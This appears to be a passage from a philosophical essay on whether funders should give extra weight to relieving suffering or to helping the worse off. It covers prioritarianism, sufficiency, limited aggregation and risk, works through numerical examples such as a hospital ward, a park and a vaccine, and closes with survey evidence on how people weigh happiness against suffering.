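So a funder who accepts the priority view could still choose either R or B. The ranking changes at a k of about 0.086, where a small gain for someone at −6 matters about 2.4 times as much as an equal gain for someone at +4. The funder has to decide whether the gain at −6 matters more than that, much as health agencies have to decide how much extra weight to give severe illness.

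The usual examples don't help much in deciding how quickly priority should decline as people become better off. Arneson describes Dolores, who is homeless and mentally ill, and Felicity, who has wealth, friends and about 100 yachts. Their lifetime well-being levels are 800 and 10,000. A bowl of gelato would give Dolores 1 unit of well-being and Felicity 3, and Arneson would give it to Dolores. Most people would probably agree, but the gap between the two women is so large that Dolores would get the gelato even if priority declined very slowly with well-being.

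The neutral level has no special role in the calculation. If everyone were 6 units better off, no harm weight could put R ahead of B. With this function, however, the change multiplies every score by the same amount, so at k = 0.1 R still scores higher than B, by 39.3 to 35.0. Other similarly shaped functions could rank the projects differently after the change, but none of them needs a boundary at zero. A funder can therefore use the priority view without knowing whether a year of severe illness falls slightly above or slightly below zero.

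Some critics doubt that the view makes sense. *Another Defence of the Priority View* (Parfit, 2012) reports that they ask how a benefit could be smaller for the person who gets it and yet improve the outcome more. If there is no distinction between how much a benefit helps someone and how much it improves the outcome, anyone who thinks R's gains matter more should have given them bigger numbers. Parfit assumes the distinction without defending it there, though he notes that egalitarians need it too. Like a harm weight, a steep curve also risks double counting if trustees put the treatment at 5 units partly because the patients are so ill.

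### Pain relief at +20 or a pleasure at +2

Priority for the worse off is easy to confuse with priority for relief, because people in pain are usually badly off. Suppose a funder can either relieve two units of pain for someone whose overall wellbeing is +20 or give two units of pure benefit to someone at +2. A weight on separate bads favours the pain relief, which scores 2*w* against 2 for the pure benefit. The priority view favours the pure benefit. At k = 0.1, going from +2 to +4 scores 0.148 and going from +20 to +22 scores 0.025, about a sixth as much. A harm weight that applies only to overall levels below zero ranks the two options equally, since both people are above zero.

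Arneson makes the same contrast with a choice between saving Felicity from a broken leg and giving Dolores, who is worse off, a wonderful holiday in the Alps. A theory that gives extra weight to bads tends to favour saving Felicity, while the priority view tends to favour the holiday. Arneson sides with the priority view. He allows that people may be disposed to react more strongly to bads than to goods, but says one can deny that this gives us any reason to act.

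Parfit describes a case in which someone who is suffering is better off, even at that moment, than someone who is not. Ruth has just climbed a mountain and is in great pain from the freezing wind, but her sense of achievement and the sublime view outweigh the pain. Jane is not suffering but is currently worse off than Ruth, though their lives as a whole are equally good. Someone who would ease Ruth's pain rather than give Jane a slightly greater benefit is giving priority to relieving suffering, not to people who are worse off. Parfit thinks we can plausibly reject that priority.

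R's patients are both ill and badly off, so we have to vary the example to see which fact makes R seem urgent. If the treatment still relieved 5 units' worth of pain for each of 100 people, but their lives were at +20, it would be good to fund but would hardly seem to deserve priority over the park. But giving patients at −6 the concerts and visitors instead of treatment still seems urgent. The patients' low level therefore explains R's appeal better than the fact that R removes something bad. Some people may still prefer treatment to concerts even when the patients and the gain are the same, but this could be because they doubt that concerts could help a very ill person so much.

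Another of Parfit's comparisons also supports giving priority to people who are worse off. In one hell, fifteen people each suffer a hundred years of agony, and in another, a billion people each suffer one minute of it. The second contains more agony in total, about 1,900 years against 1,500, but Parfit thinks the first is clearly worse. A harm weight can't explain this, because it multiplies both totals by the same number. Inequality can't explain it either, since everyone within each hell suffers equally. The priority view can explain it, because each of the fifteen is so much worse off.

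But it can do so only if it takes more than the present moment into account, because a person in agony is equally badly off during any given minute in either hell. Parfit distinguishes giving priority to people whose lives as a whole are worse, giving it to people who are worse off when they receive the benefit, and combining the two. If R's patients had very good lives until they fell ill, while B's residents had only recently escaped decades of misery, a funder who considered whole lives might well prefer the park.

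### Having enough

If everyone in the example were 56 units better off, R would take 100 people from +50 to +55, and B would take 1,000 people from +60 to +61. With the same curve at k = 0.1, R would still score higher, at about 0.27 compared with 0.24 for B. Both scores are so small that the funder would put almost any project for badly off people ahead of either. But it seems odd for R to keep any priority over B when everyone is flourishing.

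Harry Frankfurt defends the sufficiency view in *On Inequality*. He argues that economic inequality doesn't matter in itself, and that what matters morally is that each person has enough money. Roger Crisp extends the idea from money to well-being and bases it on the compassion an impartial spectator would feel for people who are badly off. That compassion ends once people are doing well enough, and so does the priority they get for being worse off. In Crisp's Beverly Hills case, the choice is between offering fine wine to the rich and offering it to the super-rich, and it is hard to see why the rich should have priority.

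How the view ranks R and B depends on where "enough" is and on what the funder counts. If the aim is for as many people as possible to have enough, and the threshold is 0, R achieves nothing, because its patients end at −1. If the threshold is +5, B brings 1,000 people up to it and R brings nobody. Counting only the people who reach the threshold ignores most of what R does for its patients, so a sensible version of the view must also count improvements below the threshold.

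In *Sufficiency or Priority?*, Benbaji describes the basic idea as giving people below a privileged level of well-being at least some priority over people above it. If that priority is a fixed multiple, the result is a harm weight with "enough" instead of the neutral level as its threshold. If the priority is absolute, the view has the same difficulties as lexical priority for severe suffering. If the threshold is +10, R's patients and B's residents are all below it, so the funder needs another rule to choose between them.

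The priority view could supply that rule. It also would not need the threshold if f were steep at low levels and almost straight at high ones. A unit would then count for nearly the same whichever flourishing person received it, and R's patients would still have priority over B's residents.

### When one person bears the risk

The best-known objection to the priority view concerns uncertain outcomes and comes from Otsuka and Voorhoeve (2009), in *Why it matters that some are worse off than others*. Weber (2014), in *Prioritarianism*, sets out their main example. A healthy young woman will soon develop one of two equally likely conditions. Without treatment, the severe one would leave her bedridden, and the slight one would make it hard for her to walk more than two kilometres.

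Each condition has its own drug, but she has to take it before anyone knows which condition she will get, and taking both drugs would make both useless. The drug for the severe condition would get her out of bed, though she would still need help to sit up or move about. The drug for the slight condition would restore her to full health. She is indifferent between the drugs, which Otsuka and Voorhoeve take to mean that both offer her the same expected gain.

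Otsuka and Voorhoeve consider a person who has an equal chance of developing a mild or a severe condition, and who is indifferent between a drug for one and a drug for the other. They argue that a stranger choosing on her behalf should be indifferent too. But if half of a group were going to develop each condition, they think the stranger should treat those who would otherwise be bedridden. The priority view favours the drug for the severe condition in both cases. Otsuka and Voorhoeve object that it overlooks the difference between weighing one person's possible gains and losses and weighing the interests of separate people.

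The priority view can conflict sharply with a patient's own interests. Suppose she has an even chance of being at −6 or +4. One drug would add 2 units if she were at −6, and the other would add 4 units if she were at +4. At k = 0.1, the first drug scores 0.165 and the second 0.110, so the priority view favors the drug with half the expected benefit. It would also rule out the treatment with an even chance of leaving someone at +10 or −9 instead of 0, as a harm weight of 2 did.

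Parfit replies with a case about two men. There is an equal chance that Tom is at 10 and Ted at 80, or the other way round. We can raise whoever is at 10 to 20, or whoever is at 80 to 91. Helping the better-off man gives both Tom and Ted a larger expected gain, but we know it will leave one of them at 10. Parfit reports that Otsuka would help the man at 10 in a case like this. Yet Tom's prospects are the same as they would be if he were the only person involved. If he could fairly complain about being left at 10 when Ted was also involved, it is hard to see why he couldn't make the same complaint if he were alone.

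Parfit also thinks we should be cautious when we take risks for someone whose wishes we don't know. If the patient is awake, respect for her autonomy may require giving her the drug she prefers, and she does nothing wrong by choosing the larger expected benefit. Weber reports a related reply from Martin O'Neill, that her indifference shows only that the gains are equally valuable *to her*, not that they have equal moral value.

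Otsuka and Voorhoeve have a second pair of cases, which Parfit illustrates with lifespans. In the one-person version, Jack can have a treatment that lets him live to 70, or one that gives him equal chances of living to 60 or 90. In the two-person version, Jack and Jill can both live to 70, or we can give Jill an even chance of living to 90 by exposing Jack to an even chance of dying at 60. The gamble seems easier to justify when Jack could gain from it himself. Parfit responds by giving priority to people with worse *prospects* as well as to people who end up worse off. The gamble raises Jack's life expectancy to 75 in the one-person version. In the two-person version, it lowers his to 65 and raises Jill's to 80, so there is less reason to take it.

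This answer works, but it complicates the theory. A funder would need to know both how well off each person will be and how well off each can expect to be, and Parfit only partly explains how to combine the two.

His point about Tom and the complaint of a patient who got the drug with half the expected benefit are both hard to answer. Funders will rarely face the one-person case. If 1,000 people each have an independent even chance of the severe condition, almost certainly about 500 of them will get it, and Otsuka and Voorhoeve agree that those people should have priority.

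The exception is when everyone shares the same luck. In *A new counterexample to prioritarianism*, Ord (2015) argues that the priority view can recommend acts that lower total well-being, increase inequality and make everyone's prospects worse, and he sees little to be said for such acts. Suppose two people will either both be at −6 or both be at +4, with equal probability. One project would give 2 units to one of them, chosen by lot, if they were at −6. The other would give 1.5 units to each if they were at +4. The first has a lower expected total gain (1 unit against 1.5), offers each person less and may leave them unequal. Yet at k = 0.1 the priority view favours it, by 0.165 to 0.093. A defender can reply, as Parfit does about Tom, that the first project helps only if things go badly, when help matters most.

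### Lowry on humanitarian organisations

In the draft paper *Prioritarianism and Humanitarianism*, Lowry argues that organisations such as Oxfam should give more weight to producing the largest benefit than to helping the worst off. Oxfam's plan for 2013–2019 allocated about 35 to 40 per cent of programme spending to saving lives in emergencies, and about 30 per cent to food systems and the fair sharing of natural resources. People in emergencies are usually worse off than those helped by development projects, so giving priority to the worst off would sometimes favour relief work even when development work would reduce poverty more.

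Lowry is responding to Samia Hurst, Nancy Mezger and Alex Mauron, who propose choosing between such projects by the principle on which they differ more. On their view, the organisation should help the needier country if doing so is much better on grounds of priority and only slightly worse on grounds of total benefit. Lowry thinks this gives priority too much weight.

Lowry's main argument divides the priority view into two parts. The maximising part expresses concern for how people's lives are going. The priority part must express some impersonal value, because it gives a worse-off person's benefit more weight than an equal benefit to someone better off, even though it is no better for the person who gets it. He tentatively suggests that this value is fellowship, a wish not to leave others behind. When all the possible recipients are badly off, he thinks concern for them should matter more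 than an impersonal value. He would therefore choose a larger benefit for badly off people over a smaller one for very badly off people, but a smaller benefit for well-off people over a larger one for very well-off people.

This is close to the opposite of the sufficiency view. It gives the rich more priority over the super-rich than it gives the starving over the hungry, which is hard to accept. It also rests on an impersonal value that Lowry can't confidently identify. And it doesn't strengthen the case for the park, because Lowry holds that the case for maximising is weak when the better-off group is already doing well, as B's residents are.

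His practical advice is more plausible than the argument for it, and an ordinary version of the priority view often supports that advice. If an emergency project would help people at −6 and a development project would help people at −4, then at k = 0.1 a small gain for the first group counts for only about 22 per cent more than the same gain for the second. The development project would be the better choice if it did just over 22 per cent more good. If it helped people at +4 instead, it would need to do about 2.7 times as much good.

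## Comparing individual claims instead of totals

A harm weight and the priority view change how much each gain counts, but both still add up the gains. A project can therefore beat R with barely noticeable gains if it reaches enough people. Suppose B were a flower bed that gave each resident at +4 a hundredth of a unit. To beat R, it would need to reach more than 50,000 of these residents on the plain sum, more than 500,000 at a harm weight of 10, and about 107,000 on the priority view at k = 0.1.

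Philosophers who think that no number of residents should outweigh the patients usually compare people's claims instead of totals. A person's claim is the reason their own stake in an option gives for choosing it. Each patient's claim is based on 5 units, and each resident's is based on a hundredth of a unit. However many residents there are, each has far less at stake than a patient.

### Why Scanlon and Kamm object to adding small gains

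Scanlon's later work defends a contractualist theory, on which moral principles must be justifiable to each person individually. Tomlin (2017), in *On Limited Aggregation*, quotes his view that one harm may be too minor to be "relevant" to another, in which case we should always prevent the more serious harm, however many people would suffer the lesser one. Frances Kamm's Principle of Irrelevant Utilities similarly excludes some gains and losses as too small to consider when others have much more at stake. In one of her cases, we can either save one person's life or save another person's life and also cure a third person's sore throat. Kamm thinks the sore throat should not determine whom we save.

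This approach starts from the separateness of people's lives. The traveller on the expedition gets 10 units of good in return for her 9 units of bad, but no one person receives the total good from the flower bed. Nagel described a method that compares competing claims one pair of people at a time, though he thought a plausible morality would also be influenced by adding claims up.

Chappell replies in *Only Aggregationists Respect the Separateness of Persons* that a utilitarian can take separateness seriously. The better kind of utilitarian has a distinct desire for each person's well-being, rather than caring only about the total and treating people as interchangeable, like dollar bills. A funder of this kind who chose the flower bed would be acting on a very large number of separate concerns. That seems coherent, so the separateness of persons doesn't by itself rule out adding. The case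 against adding depends more on how hard it is to believe that flower beds could outweigh severe illness.

Refusing ever to add up claims is also hard to accept. If B gave a million residents 4.9 units each, R would still win every comparison between one patient and one resident. According to *On the Moral Importance of Numbers*, opponents of aggregation seem forced to deny that we should help the greater number in such cases. The usual compromise is limited aggregation, which allows a funder to add up claims only if they are strong enough compared with the strongest opposing claim.

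### Voorhoeve's procedure

Voorhoeve (2014), in *How should we aggregate competing claims?*, defends a version called Aggregate Relevant Claims. A funder choosing between two projects would apply it as follows:

1. Measure the strength of each person's claim. A claim is stronger the more the person would gain and the worse off she would otherwise be.
2. Find the strongest claim that competes with it.
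3. Drop the claim if it is too weak by comparison to be relevant.
4. Add up the strengths of the remaining claims on each side and choose the project with the larger sum.

If we measure claims by size of gain alone, each of R's patients has a claim of 5 and each of B's residents has a claim of 1, which is a fifth as strong. Suppose a claim is relevant only if it is at least a quarter as strong as its strongest competitor. The residents' claims then do not count, and R wins however many residents there are. If the threshold is a tenth instead, their claims count in full and B wins by 1,000 to 500. The break-even ratio is therefore 1 if the residents' claims are relevant, and no ratio is high enough for B to win if they are not.

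Voorhoeve also counts how badly off people are, but doesn't specify how much weight this should get. One option is to use the priority view's curve at k = 0.1. A patient's claim is then 0.717 and a resident's is 0.064, about 9 per cent as strong.

| Relevance requires at least | Size of gain alone | Adjusted for how badly off people are |
|---|---|---|
| A quarter of the strongest claim | R at any size of B | R at any size of B |
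| A tenth | B | R at any size of B |
| A twentieth | B | R, unless B serves more than 1,124 people |

Giving extra weight to people who are worse off can therefore affect the result in two ways. It increases R's sum, and it can make the residents' claims irrelevant.

### How strong a claim has to be

The fractions in the table are arbitrary. Voorhoeve (2015), in *Why One Should Count only Claims with which One Can Sympathize*, instead proposes a test for relevance. A person's weaker claim is relevant if, when she could satisfy either it or the strongest competing claim, morality would permit her to choose her own. Someone about to become paraplegic may spend her own money on preventing it instead of curing a stranger's fatal illness, but someone about to get a headache may not. Enough cases of paraplegia can therefore outweigh a death, but no number of headaches can.

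Many people share this pair of judgements. Voorhoeve cites an online survey of 532 people, mainly philosophy students at the London School of Economics and subscribers to a European philosophy mailing list. About 64 per cent said that enough cases of paraplegia could outweigh one death but no number of headaches could. About 31 per cent said that neither could, and only 4 per cent said that both could. Voorhoeve notes that the sample probably doesn't represent even philosophers, because people interested in aggregation were more likely to respond.

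John Halstead objects that philosophers could keep adjusting the rules to produce the judgements they want. Voorhoeve answers that moral principles and judgements about cases normally support each other. The test also has its own rationale. If even the person with the headache ought to put the stranger first, then everyone involved should agree, each from their own position, on who has priority. Their claims still conflict when one person faces paraplegia and the other faces death.

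For R and B, the question is whether a resident may keep one unit for herself when she could give a patient five. People often spend money on a pleasant evening when it would do a sick stranger more good, and common-sense morality mostly allows this. That suggests that the residents' claims are relevant and that, judging only by the size of the gains, B should be funded. Singer's principle is much stricter. If it required a resident to give up her unit, her claim would be irrelevant, and R should be funded however large B is. So the more that is required of individuals, the fewer claims a funder may add up. This is odd, because it is not obvious why the choice between a hospital ward and a park should depend on how much the residents may spend on themselves.

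### Where harm relief enters

The procedure does not refer to harm or benefit. R's patients have strong claims because they would gain a lot and are badly off. If B instead raised 200 residents from +4 to +9, each would gain as much as a patient. Measured by size alone, their claims would be just as strong, and B would win by 1,000 to 500 under any standard of relevance. R would also lose if it raised 500 patients from −6 to −5. It would still provide 500 units of relief, but no patient would have a stronger claim than a resident.

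The procedure can even give pure benefit unlimited priority over relief. Suppose one project would raise a single person from +4 to +9, and another would cure any number of people of mild headaches, a gain of half a unit each. If a claim must be at least a quarter as strong as the strongest claim to be relevant, the headaches are not relevant, and the funder should choose the one person's pure benefit however many people have headaches. Taking account of how badly off people are could change this, but only for headache sufferers whose lives were going worse than that person's.

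A defender of relief can add the premise that claims to relief are stronger than claims to equally large pure benefits. Scanlon's judgement that the man has a weaker claim to help with his monument than with his food might support this premise. If claims to relief were three times as strong, each patient would have a claim of 15, and the residents' claims would be irrelevant even if a claim had to be only a tenth as strong as a patient's to be relevant. But the premise applies a harm weight to claims, so it needs the same kind of defence as any other harm weight.

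The premise could also affect which claims count as relevant under Voorhoeve's test. Singer's principle requires people to prevent bad things but not to promote good ones. If that is right, a resident might have to give up her unit to relieve a patient, but be free to keep it when a stranger would miss a pure benefit of 5. Her claim would then be irrelevant against relief but relevant against an equally large pure benefit. This result would not follow if individuals had equally strong duties to relieve and to benefit.

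### When a third project changes the ranking

Suppose a claim is relevant only if it is at least a tenth as strong as the strongest claim, and we measure strength by size alone, so that B beats R. The funder then learns that it could instead pay for Project E, an operation that would raise one person from −15 to +5. Her claim is 20, so claims below 2, including the residents', become irrelevant. The patients' claims of 5 remain relevant, and R beats E by 500 to 20. The funder should therefore switch from B to R because E is available, although it will not fund E either way.

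Alastair Norcross, Parfit and Halstead have all used cases like this against limited aggregation. If the funder isn't sure whether E is possible, it apparently ought to investigate, even though it already knows it won't choose E. Helping R's patients also doesn't seem to show respect for the person who needs the operation, since she gets nothing.

Voorhoeve replies with an example about a spare room. You may keep the room empty instead of taking in an asylum seeker, because taking someone in goes beyond your duty. Then a friend whom you once promised a stay asks to use it. You may not refuse him just to keep your privacy, but you may refuse him to house the asylum seeker. If you have to have a guest anyway, you might prefer to do the greater good. Your friend's request has then led you to take in the asylum seeker, although your friend doesn't get the room. Voorhoeve says the person facing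 death has a similar effect. It would be disrespectful to pass over her in favour of minor claims, but not in favour of serious ones.

The example shows that an option can reasonably affect a choice without being the one chosen. It is less convincing as a model for an impartial funder, because it depends on your freedom to favour yourself, and the funder gives up nothing of its own whichever project it chooses.

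In practice, the funder also has to decide which alternatives to consider. Nearly every funder that can afford a park could pay to save someone's life somewhere. If those lives are among the competing claims, B's residents will almost never have relevant claims, whatever happens to R. Daniel Hausman objects on similar grounds that limited aggregation would make it wrong for public health systems to treat minor ailments. Voorhoeve answers that a cold sometimes turns into a life-threatening lung infection, and that citizens may be willing to pay more for a system that covers minor ailments. A foundation with a fixed budget can use the first reply but probably not the second, because funding a park is unlikely to increase its budget.

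### Projects that help people with different needs

All of R's patients have equally strong claims, as do all of B's residents. But real projects help people with different needs, and Tomlin shows that this makes it unclear which claim should set the standard for relevance.

In his example, ten cases of mild impairment outweigh one of severe impairment, and ten cases of severe impairment outweigh one death, but mild impairment isn't relevant to death. A lifeboat crew is on its way to save 100 people from mild impairment instead of saving ten others from severe impairment. The crew then learns that a dying person is with the 100. If the strongest claim on either side determines which claims are relevant, the 100 claims no longer count, and the ten people facing severe impairment outweigh the one facing death. The crew should then turn around and save the ten, because the group it was going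 to save now includes a dying person.

The alternative is to compare each claim only with claims on the other side. Suppose one group contains a dying person and someone facing mild impairment, while the other contains ten people facing severe impairment and a billion facing mild impairment. The mild claim in the first group counts because it competes with severe impairment, while the billion mild claims in the second group don't count because they compete with death. If the ten severe claims only just outweigh the death, adding the single mild claim could make it right to help two people instead of a billion and ten. Tomlin tries other rules, but fears that none can avoid both kinds of problem.

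Joe Horton has raised a related dilemma. Hart (2025), in *Limited aggregation's non-fatal non-dilemma*, argues that limited aggregation can avoid one half of it and live with the other. Suppose a hospital can help only one ward in each of two pairs:

- Ward A has one dying man, and Ward B has five people who will each lose a limb.
- Ward C has 100 people facing paraplegia, and Ward D has 1,000 people who will each lose a finger.

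Five limbs outweigh one death, and 1,000 fingers outweigh 100 cases of paraplegia, so the hospital should help B and D. But if the hospital merges A with C and B with D, and can help only one merged ward, Hart thinks it should help A and C.

Hart matches each claim with the relevant opposing claim closest to it in strength. The loss of a limb is closer to paraplegia than to death, so the 100 paraplegia claims cancel the five limb claims. No remaining claim can outweigh the death, because losing a finger is not relevant to dying. Under this rule, a winning group cannot start losing after receiving more and stronger claims than its rival, which Hart agrees would be a devastating result. Two winning groups can still lose when combined. Hart compares this to a football team that wins because its players work well together, although each is weaker than the opposing player in his position.

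The comparison makes the reversal easier to understand. But Hart also holds that the hospital should treat the two choices separately unless one choice limits its options in the other. A foundation that made two independent grants could therefore help B and D, while one that had to bundle the same applications should help A and C. It would be hard to explain to the dying man why bundling the applications should make this difference.

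Some philosophers who know these objections still defend limited aggregation. Mann's *The relevance view* responds to Tomlin's charge that limited aggregation violates plausible requirements of consistency. The abstract of Mann's doctoral thesis, *The Relevance View* (2026), starts from the same pair of judgements as Voorhoeve, that weaker claims can together outweigh a stronger one in some cases but not in others. Any defence has to explain those judgements without implying that the lifeboat should turn away from the dying person.

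### Separate choices that combine badly

It seems wrong to cure many people's headaches instead of saving a life, but acceptable to expose someone to a tiny risk of death to cure his headache, as we might by driving to a pharmacy for him. Dougherty (2013), in *Aggregation, Beneficence and Chance*, argues that these judgements are inconsistent, since if anyone takes the tiny risk often enough, he will probably cure many headaches and someone will die as a result. Horton (2020), in *Aggregation, Risk, and Reductio*, also uses risk to argue that no version of limited aggregation can be adequate.

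Wu, in *Aggregation and Reductio*, defends limited aggregation, but first shows that the problem does not depend on risk. Suppose that saving 20 arms takes priority over saving one life, saving 20 fingers takes priority over saving one arm, and saving one life takes priority over saving any number of fingers. A rescuer faces three choices, each involving different people:

| Day | Rescuer saves | Rescuer passes over |
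|---|---|---|
| Monday | 40 arms | 2 lives |
| Tuesday | 1,600 fingers | 80 arms |
| Wednesday | 1 life | 3,200 fingers |

Limited aggregation supports each choice on its own. Together, the choices save one life, 40 arms and 1,600 fingers, when the rescuer could have saved two lives, 80 arms and 3,200 fingers. The result is half as good in every category, though it is not worse for every individual, because the two outcomes save different people. If the rescuer had to choose between the two sets of people at once, any plausible version of limited aggregation would favour the larger set.

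Wu describes two ways to respond. The rescuer could consider only the people whose fate depends on the present choice, and so make the three choices in the table. Or she could compare whole sequences of choices in advance, and save the two lives, the 80 arms and the 3,200 fingers. Horton objects that the first approach requires a series of choices whose final result it would forbid as a single choice. The second makes the right choice on Monday depend on later events, such as whether a rescuer with a weak heart lives until Tuesday. Wu replies that each objection persuades only someone who already accepts the other approach.

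Wu also points out that other common judgements conflict in similar ways. You need not give up a tiny fraction of a cent so that a stranger can gain a dollar, but you should give up a dollar if a vast number of strangers would each gain one. Yet the larger sacrifice could be the sum of many tiny ones, each of which you were free to refuse. So limited aggregation is not uniquely strange, but the example again depends on people's freedom to favour themselves, which an impartial allocator doesn't have.

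A funder that makes many grants from one budget can foresee their combined result, so it has good reason to compare whole programmes. Its reason to choose R or B would then depend partly on its other grants. This is awkward for trustees who vote on one application at a time, but it is better than knowingly doing half as much good of every kind.

### Claims before and after the outcome is known

Risk creates a separate problem, because the strength of a person's claim can depend on when we measure it. Before the outcome is known, we can multiply the size of her possible loss by its probability. Afterwards, she has either suffered the full loss or escaped it. Philosophers call these two ways of measuring the *ex ante* and *ex post* approaches.

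Suppose Project V would vaccinate a million people, each of whom otherwise has a 1-in-2,000 chance of an illness that would leave them 5 units worse off. V would prevent about 500 cases and a loss of 2,500 units, five times the benefit of R. If claims are judged before anyone falls ill, each person's claim to the vaccine is 5 × 1/2,000 = 0.0025, while each of R's patients has a claim of 5. Even if a claim needs to be only a hundredth as strong as the strongest one to be relevant, the vaccine claims are too weak, so R takes priority. If claims are judged by what will happen, about 500 people have claims of 5 each. Their claims are as strong as those of R's 100 patients, so V takes priority, by 2,500 units to 500.

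Some philosophers accept the *ex ante* result in similar cases. Tomlin reports that Michael Otsuka uses Kamm's principle to explain why we should not add up many people's complaints about a low risk of death when someone else is certain to suffer serious harm.

### Rescue and prevention

In *Prevention, Rescue, and Tiny Risks*, Kelleher (2013) asks whether health systems should give priority to patients who need rescue now. The epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose pointed out that slightly reducing a low risk for very many people can prevent many deaths. If 300 million people each have a 2-in-10-million chance of dying from a disease, halving that risk saves about 30 lives. Yet each person's risk falls by only 1 in 10 million, which is no more than the risk an average American accepts on an average car trip. It might seem reasonable for everyone to give up such a small benefit to save someone who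 is dying.

Tony Hope uses a story about a trapped miner to argue against comparing individual claims instead of totals. Each rescuer has a 1-in-1,000 chance of dying in a party of 100, but only a 1-in-10,000 chance in a party of 100,000. Each would therefore prefer the larger party, but about ten of its members will die to save one miner. Kelleher objects that Hope's rescuers take on new risks, whereas a health system that pays for treatment only leaves existing risks in place. This difference matters if causing harm is worse than failing to prevent it, but it doesn't change how many people die.

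In Norman Daniels's example, Alice will die unless she gets five tablets. Five other people each have a 1-in-5 chance of dying from the same disease, and one tablet each would remove that risk. Either use of the tablets saves one life on average, but Daniels thinks we have a stronger obligation to Alice because she is worse off. He treats this only as a tie-breaker, so he would still vaccinate a million people if that saved five lives and the alternative saved one. Kelleher asks why Alice's stronger claim should decide the first case but not the second, since no individual in the larger group has a stronger claim than before.

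Dan Brock and Daniel Wikler avoid this difficulty by judging claims by what will happen. If one of the five others is going to die, that person's claim is as strong as Alice's, even though nobody knows which of the five it is. Kelleher thinks this makes claims depend too much on luck. Suppose Alice has a 99 per cent chance of dying, and we cure someone else's headache instead of helping her. If she happens to survive, this view implies that she never had a claim to our help, which Kelleher finds clearly mistaken. A defender could reply that we had excellent evidence of a very strong claim and were wrong to ignore it, but this would still mean that we did not wrong Alice.

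Kelleher agrees with Daniels that Alice has the strongest claim, but denies that this settles whom to help. He imagines two automated firing squads, only one of which we can stop. The first will shoot the one person in front of it. The second will shoot one of 1,000 people, chosen at random. Kelleher sees no moral reason to stop the first squad instead of the second, although the one person has a claim 1,000 times as strong as anyone else's. He concludes that we should not compare claims one at a time in cases like this, and so does not object to preventing more deaths by slightly reducing many people's risks.

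Daniels, Brock and Wikler, and Kelleher therefore all favour prevention when it saves more lives. Kelleher takes this agreement as further support, though he admits he has no decisive argument and relies mostly on the firing squad example. Otsuka disagrees. But the example is strong, because spreading a certain death over 1,000 people doesn't make it less bad for whoever dies.

Kelleher also considers whether rescue should come first because people can reduce small risks themselves, for instance by eating better. He replies that some patients who now need rescue could have done the same earlier. He adds that an individual may reasonably not bother to reduce a tiny risk. The public benefits only when very many people reduce theirs, so they may need outside help.

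For a funder that uses the *ex ante* approach, how widely a risk is spread matters as well as how much harm a project would avert. If V's 500 cases were all going to occur among 1,000 people with an even chance of falling ill, each person would have a claim of 2.5, half as strong as a patient's. V would then beat R by 2,500 to 500 at either of the standards first applied to R and B, even though the vaccine would prevent the same number of cases as before and each case would be just as bad. The same issue arises when contractualists compare malaria nets with work on existential risks, since such work may have an extremely small chance of saving any particular person.

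## How the public, health agencies and charities weigh relief against benefit

Most of the theories require a number that philosophers rarely supply, such as the harm weight, how much extra priority the worse off get, or how strong a claim must be to count as relevant. Psychologists have asked members of the public for such numbers, and health agencies and charities have had to choose some in order to spend their budgets.

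### How much happiness people want for a given amount of suffering

*Population ethical intuitions* (Caviola, Althaus and colleagues, 2022) reports nine experiments with 5,776 participants. In the first, 474 Americans recruited online were split into two groups. One group imagined a world of 1,000 people, some always extremely happy, as if falling in love, and the rest always extremely unhappy, as if being tortured. They said what percentage would have to be happy for it to be better that the world existed. The average answer was about 76 per cent, or roughly three happy people for each unhappy one. The other group imagined that everyone's life was a mixture of the two states, and said on average that people would have to be happy about 75 per cent of the time.

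This ratio is not a harm weight, because torture is probably more intense than falling in love. A second experiment therefore gave 356 people a scale from −100, the worst suffering imaginable, to +100, the greatest bliss imaginable. A very mild feeling was at −1 or +1. Different groups considered different combinations, and wanted these percentages of people to be happy:

| | Against extreme suffering | Against mild suffering |
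|---|---|---|
| Extreme happiness | 72% | 62% |
| Mild happiness | 82% | 65% |

A harm weight is hard to derive from these answers. If "mild" means 1 and "extreme" means 100, a world that is 82 per cent mildly happy and 18 per cent extremely unhappy breaks even at a weight of about 0.05, so suffering would count for much less than happiness. But a world that is 62 per cent extremely happy and 38 per cent mildly unhappy breaks even at a weight of about 160. Participants may have taken "mild" to mean more than 1, but even at 10 the weights would be about 0.5 and 16. They seem to have wanted a comfortable majority of happy people, adjusted a little for intensity, rather than working out how much happiness makes up for how much suffering.

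The third experiment is the most useful for comparing equal units of happiness and suffering, because its 278 participants read that both were mild and equally intense, and that anyone who had an hour of each would consider the two hours neutral overall. They still wanted about 62 per cent of people to be happy, or people to be happy about 60 per cent of the time, which gives happiness-to-suffering ratios of 1.6 and 1.5. Caviola and colleagues conclude that people tend to give suffering more moral weight, as well as thinking it is more intense. But the most common answer was 51 per cent, and 37 per cent of participants said 50 or 51, as someone who weighed the two equally would.

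A funder who used the average answer, 1.6, as a harm weight would still build the park, because R would be worth 800 and B would be worth 1,000.

The answers about single lives also make the average answer a doubtful guide for funders. Someone who was happy 55 per cent of the time would consider her own life good on balance, but the average participant would say it was not good enough to be worth having. Bradley raised this problem with the expedition. A funder can avoid it by treating trade-offs within a life differently from trade-offs between people, but the participants treated the two almost identically.

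### Whether the answers are symmetrical

Two other experiments in the series had a different result. In one, 157 people imagined adding one person to a world of a million people whose lives were neutral. On a seven-point scale with a midpoint of 4, they rated adding someone at +100 as 5.06 and adding someone at −100 as 3.08, about equally far from the midpoint. In the other, another 369 people imagined adding someone to an empty world or to one with 10 billion people whose lives were neutral, and the result was similar.

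The philosopher William MacAskill cites this finding in *What We Owe the Future* (2022) as showing that people's judgements about creating happy and unhappy people are symmetrical. His reading is accurate for the question the participants answered, but he omits the experiments in which participants wanted more happiness than suffering, and another in which 789 people compared populations of different sizes. Those 789 people preferred 10,000 happy people to 1,000, but 1 billion to 10 billion, perhaps because some still worried about crowding. With unhappy populations, they always preferred the smaller one, and more strongly as the numbers grew.

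The rating scale is also a weak test of symmetry. Someone who thinks a tortured life is ten times as bad as a blissful life is good could reasonably rate the first change "much worse" and the second "much better", which are equally far from the midpoint.

But the earlier question was about when a world would be "overall positive", and that wording may have produced some of the asymmetry. People may want a clear majority of happy people before they call a world positive. If they would want an equally clear majority of unhappy people before calling it "overall negative", they weigh happiness and suffering equally and are undecided about the worlds in between. Also asking when a world would be "overall negative" would help to settle this.

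Caviola and colleagues say the ratio depended heavily on framing in their preliminary studies. In one, they asked 172 people about pushing a button to create a world with 10 people who generally suffer and some number who are generally happy. The median participant wanted 100 happy people for each unhappy one. An earlier pilot study by Paul Rozin and Edward Royzman, with only 14 participants, had an even more extreme result. Participants considered a button that would give one person a minute of intense pain and ten others a minute of similarly intense pleasure. Nobody would push it, and all but one said no number of people feeling the pleasure would be enough.

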